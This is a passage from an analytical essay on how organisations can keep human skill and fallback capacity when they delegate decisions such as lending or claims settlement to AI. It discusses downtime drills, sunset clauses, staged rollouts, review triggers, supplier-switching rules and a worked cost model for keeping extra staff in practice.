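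When an organisation only encourages people to practise a skill, it is hard to check whether they do. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. Pilots may also practise the wrong skills, since Casner and colleagues found that they had more trouble with mental tasks than with handling the controls. A bank that wanted its officers to keep their ability to judge loans would need them to decide before seeing the system's recommendation.

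Hospitals practise working without their electronic records. In a downtime drill, nurses write orders on paper forms, staff report laboratory results by phone, and someone later enters everything into the computer. Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh (2014) surveyed 50 large American health care organisations and found that 48 had unexpectedly lost their records system in the previous three years. At 70% of the organisations, at least one failure had lasted more than eight hours.

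Staff may not follow a backup procedure even when one exists. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018) examined 76 reports of patient safety problems during electronic health record outages. In almost half, the hospital had no procedure or staff did not follow it. This doesn't show how often procedures fail, because staff are less likely to file a report when everything goes well. Drills are also usually much shorter than the worst outages. After a cyberattack in October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center worked without its electronic records for nearly a month.

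Real failures also give people practice. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, periodic AI failures left people with 2.7 times as much skill as they had without failures, though the earlier doubts about the model also apply to this result. A planned drill provides the same practice at a time when the organisation can cope with the disruption.

### Permission that expires

Delegation often continues because nobody has to decide whether it should. A bank's board could instead authorise its AI lending system for three years, after which loan officers would take over the decisions unless the board voted to renew the authorisation. Legislators call such an expiry date a sunset clause. It requires little beyond the time spent on the review.

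Sunset clauses sometimes end the laws they apply to. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it. Sunset clauses on surveillance powers have a mixed record. Congress set 16 provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept extending the other two until 2020, when they lapsed because the House and Senate could not agree on terms.

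Texas has reviewed its state agencies in this way since 1977. It has abolished or merged dozens, but most agencies survive, usually with changes to how they work. An expiry date can also give bargaining power to people with other aims. In 2017 a dispute over unrelated bills kept the legislature from renewing the agency that licenses doctors, and the governor had to call a special session to save it.

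A deadline is a credible threat only if the organisation can manage without the system. The Post Office kept extending its Horizon contract because it could not manage without Horizon. A bank's board could avoid this by renewing its system only if officers had recently handled a sample of applications without it. If the officers failed, the board would still have to renew the system for a while, but it would know it had lost its fallback and could pay to rebuild it.

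### Comparison sites

Staged adoption helps people learn whether a change did harm. Suppose a bank with 40 branches automates lending at 32 and leaves loan officers in charge at eight chosen at random. The next year, the share of loans that go bad rises from 3% to 5% at the automated branches. If it also rises to 5% at the other eight, the cause is probably the economy. If it stays at 3% there, the system is the more likely cause. The officers at those eight branches also stay in practice.

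Mexico tested a programme of cash payments to poor families by introducing it in stages, starting with 320 villages in 1998 and adding 186 others in late 1999. By comparing the two groups before the second one joined, researchers showed that the payments kept more children in school. After that, they could no longer use the comparison to measure effects that took longer to appear.

A bank would also be tempted to end the comparison early, because the eight branches cost more to run and answer applicants more slowly. If it stops after two years, it will miss any fault that first appears in year four of a loan. The comparison can also become unreliable without anyone noticing if officers at the eight branches start asking a chatbot for advice, or if managers send the difficult cases there.

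### Limits that trigger a review

People who have come to accept a change may keep finding reasons not to review it. They can guard against this by agreeing in advance on a limit, measured from a fixed starting level, that triggers a review. US stock exchanges use a similar rule, stopping trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7% in a day. The rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, without anyone having to debate during a panic whether to stop.

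Limits can backfire or become ineffective. China introduced a rule for halting stock trading in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. The US Congress has raised, extended or redefined its legal limit on government debt more than 75 times since 1960.

When organizations delegate decisions to AI, it would make sense to limit the loss of skilled people as well as the number of errors. The limit has to leave enough time to replace those people. Suppose a bank loses two loan officers a year and needs at least three to train newcomers. Replacements take a year to approve and recruit, and two more to train. The bank will lose six officers in those three years, so it has to start replacing them while it still has nine. If it began with twelve, it would reach that point after only eighteen months, when nine officers might seem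 like plenty.

### Easier switching between suppliers

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, aims to reduce dependence on a single supplier. Cloud customers can leave a provider with no more than two months' notice, and the old provider must normally complete the move within 30 days. From January 2027, providers may not charge customers for switching. It is too early to know how many more customers will switch, and technical differences between services will remain.

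Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a supplier must return a financial firm's data in an easily accessible format when the contract ends. For a bank that wants to give lending decisions back to loan officers, the main benefit of such rules is access to its old loan files, which it could use to train the officers.

### What it costs to keep people in practice

An imaginary insurer employs 100 people to settle claims, then automates the work and keeps 10 to supervise the system. A rival keeps 25, with 10 supervising at any time while the other 15 settle claims without AI, and they regularly swap roles. The rival's staff therefore settle about 15% of claims themselves, somewhat less than the 20% of tasks that Park and colleagues tested. If each employee costs $80,000, the extra 15 cost $1.2 million a year.

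Then a court bans the system that both firms use, and each needs 100 people again. Suppose a skilled employee can train one recruit in six months while still doing a full job. The first insurer grows from 10 people to 20, then 40, then 80, and reaches 100 after two years. The rival goes from 25 to 50 to 100 in one year. While rebuilding, the first insurer is short 125 person-years of work and the rival 62.5. If each missing person-year costs a firm $200,000 in late claims and lost customers, after subtracting the wages it saves, returning to human staff costs the first insurer $25 million and the rival $12.5 million.

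Keeping the extra 15 people therefore saves $12.5 million if the firm has to return to human decisions. Keeping them breaks even when the yearly chance of having to return is 1.2/12.5, or 9.6%.

| Assumptions | Yearly cost of the extra 15 | Saving in an unplanned return | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $1.2m | $12.5m | 9.6% |
| The claims the 15 settle are worth half their pay | $0.6m | $12.5m | 4.8% |
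| Half of the first insurer's 10 supervisors have lost the skill | $1.2m | $22m | 5.5% |
| Delays also cost claimants $200,000 per missing person-year | $1.2m | $25m | 4.8% |

Nobody has good figures for how often firms have to withdraw an AI system without warning, but data on technology failures give a rough comparison. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). Almost a third began with an outside supplier or another third party, and two thirds of all incidents caused little or no disruption. If third-party incidents are as likely to be disruptive as the rest, about 2% of firms a year have one that causes real disruption.

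At 2% a year, the extra staff would save the rival an average of $250,000 a year, about a fifth of what they cost. Most incidents are temporary, so the chance of having to abandon a system for good may be even lower. But these figures leave out systems withdrawn because they turned out to be unlawful or unfair, as Robodebt did. An ordinary insurer could reasonably decide that 15 extra people are too many and keep three or four. A hospital or a benefits agency, where each missing person-year does much more harm, could justify keeping more.

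### When competitors do not pay

The main objection to all these measures is that a firm that pays for fallback capacity will lose to one that doesn't. In the example, the rival that keeps extra staff saves $6 million a year in wages, compared with the first insurer's $7.2 million, and that $1.2 million difference may matter in a market with thin profits. If the yearly chance of an unplanned return is 7%, the extra staff are worth keeping only if harm to claimants is counted as well as the insurer's own losses. Requiring all insurers to keep fallback capacity would remove the disadvantage, as in the earlier example of two competing banks.

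Regulators have imposed such costs on whole industries:

- After a US airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009 because its captain reacted wrongly to a stall, the FAA required all large airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls and to fly by hand in difficult situations. In 2013 it estimated the cost of its new training rules at $274 million to $354 million and the benefits at $689 million. Airlines had until 2019 to comply with the hand-flying rules, ten years after the crash.
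- Sweden has required its largest banks to provide cash services since 2021, although most Swedes now pay electronically. The law did not make shops accept cash, so it preserved only part of the fallback.
- Most members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, and many governments pass part of this duty on to oil companies. Members released more than 180 million barrels after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

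DORA works the same way for European finance, and the ECB (2025) said its cloud guide would help ensure a "level playing field" for the banks it supervises. In these cases firms stayed in business while paying for capacity they hoped not to use, so the objection does not hold everywhere. But all of these rules protect against dangers people had already seen. A regulator may find it harder to make firms pay for loan officers before any AI lending system has failed badly.

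Rules between countries are also harder to enforce. Australia has held less oil than the International Energy Agency's rules require since 2012 but remains a member. A government that feared falling behind in military AI would have a much stronger reason to break the rules than one trying to save money on oil storage.

### If AI greatly outperformed people

Some of these measures depend on people being roughly as good as the system. Suppose AI wrongly decides 0.5% of loan applications and officers wrongly decide 5%. If officers handle 15% of 36,000 applications a year to stay in practice, they would make 270 mistakes where the system would have made 27, so about 240 more applicants a year would get a wrong decision. The comparison branches would also show every year that officers make more mistakes, and applicants could fairly ask why the bank still used officers there.

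Practice on old files or in a simulator avoids this problem, because no applicant depends on the answer. Airlines already use simulators for manoeuvres that would be too dangerous with passengers aboard. The officers would still be worse than the system, so they could provide an emergency service but not fully replace it. Exit plans and the Data Act would still work for switching between AI suppliers. Error rates might never reach the level that triggers a review, but having too few practised officers would still trigger one.

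Expiry dates would also still work in law, since a board or parliament could refuse to renew a system that it could not outperform. But each refusal would mean giving up more as AI improved, so renewal would probably become routine. Yao argues that even if AI carried out every task perfectly, somebody would still have to decide which goals it should pursue and whose interests count. A parliament could extend a benefit to people who care for a sick relative, for example, even if no official could calculate the payments as well as the system.

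That kind of control requires a different skill from doing the work. Officials would need to know enough to check whether the system was following the new rule, perhaps by testing it on invented claims they had already worked out themselves. If they had to get the answers from the same system, they could not tell whether it had carried out parliament's decision.
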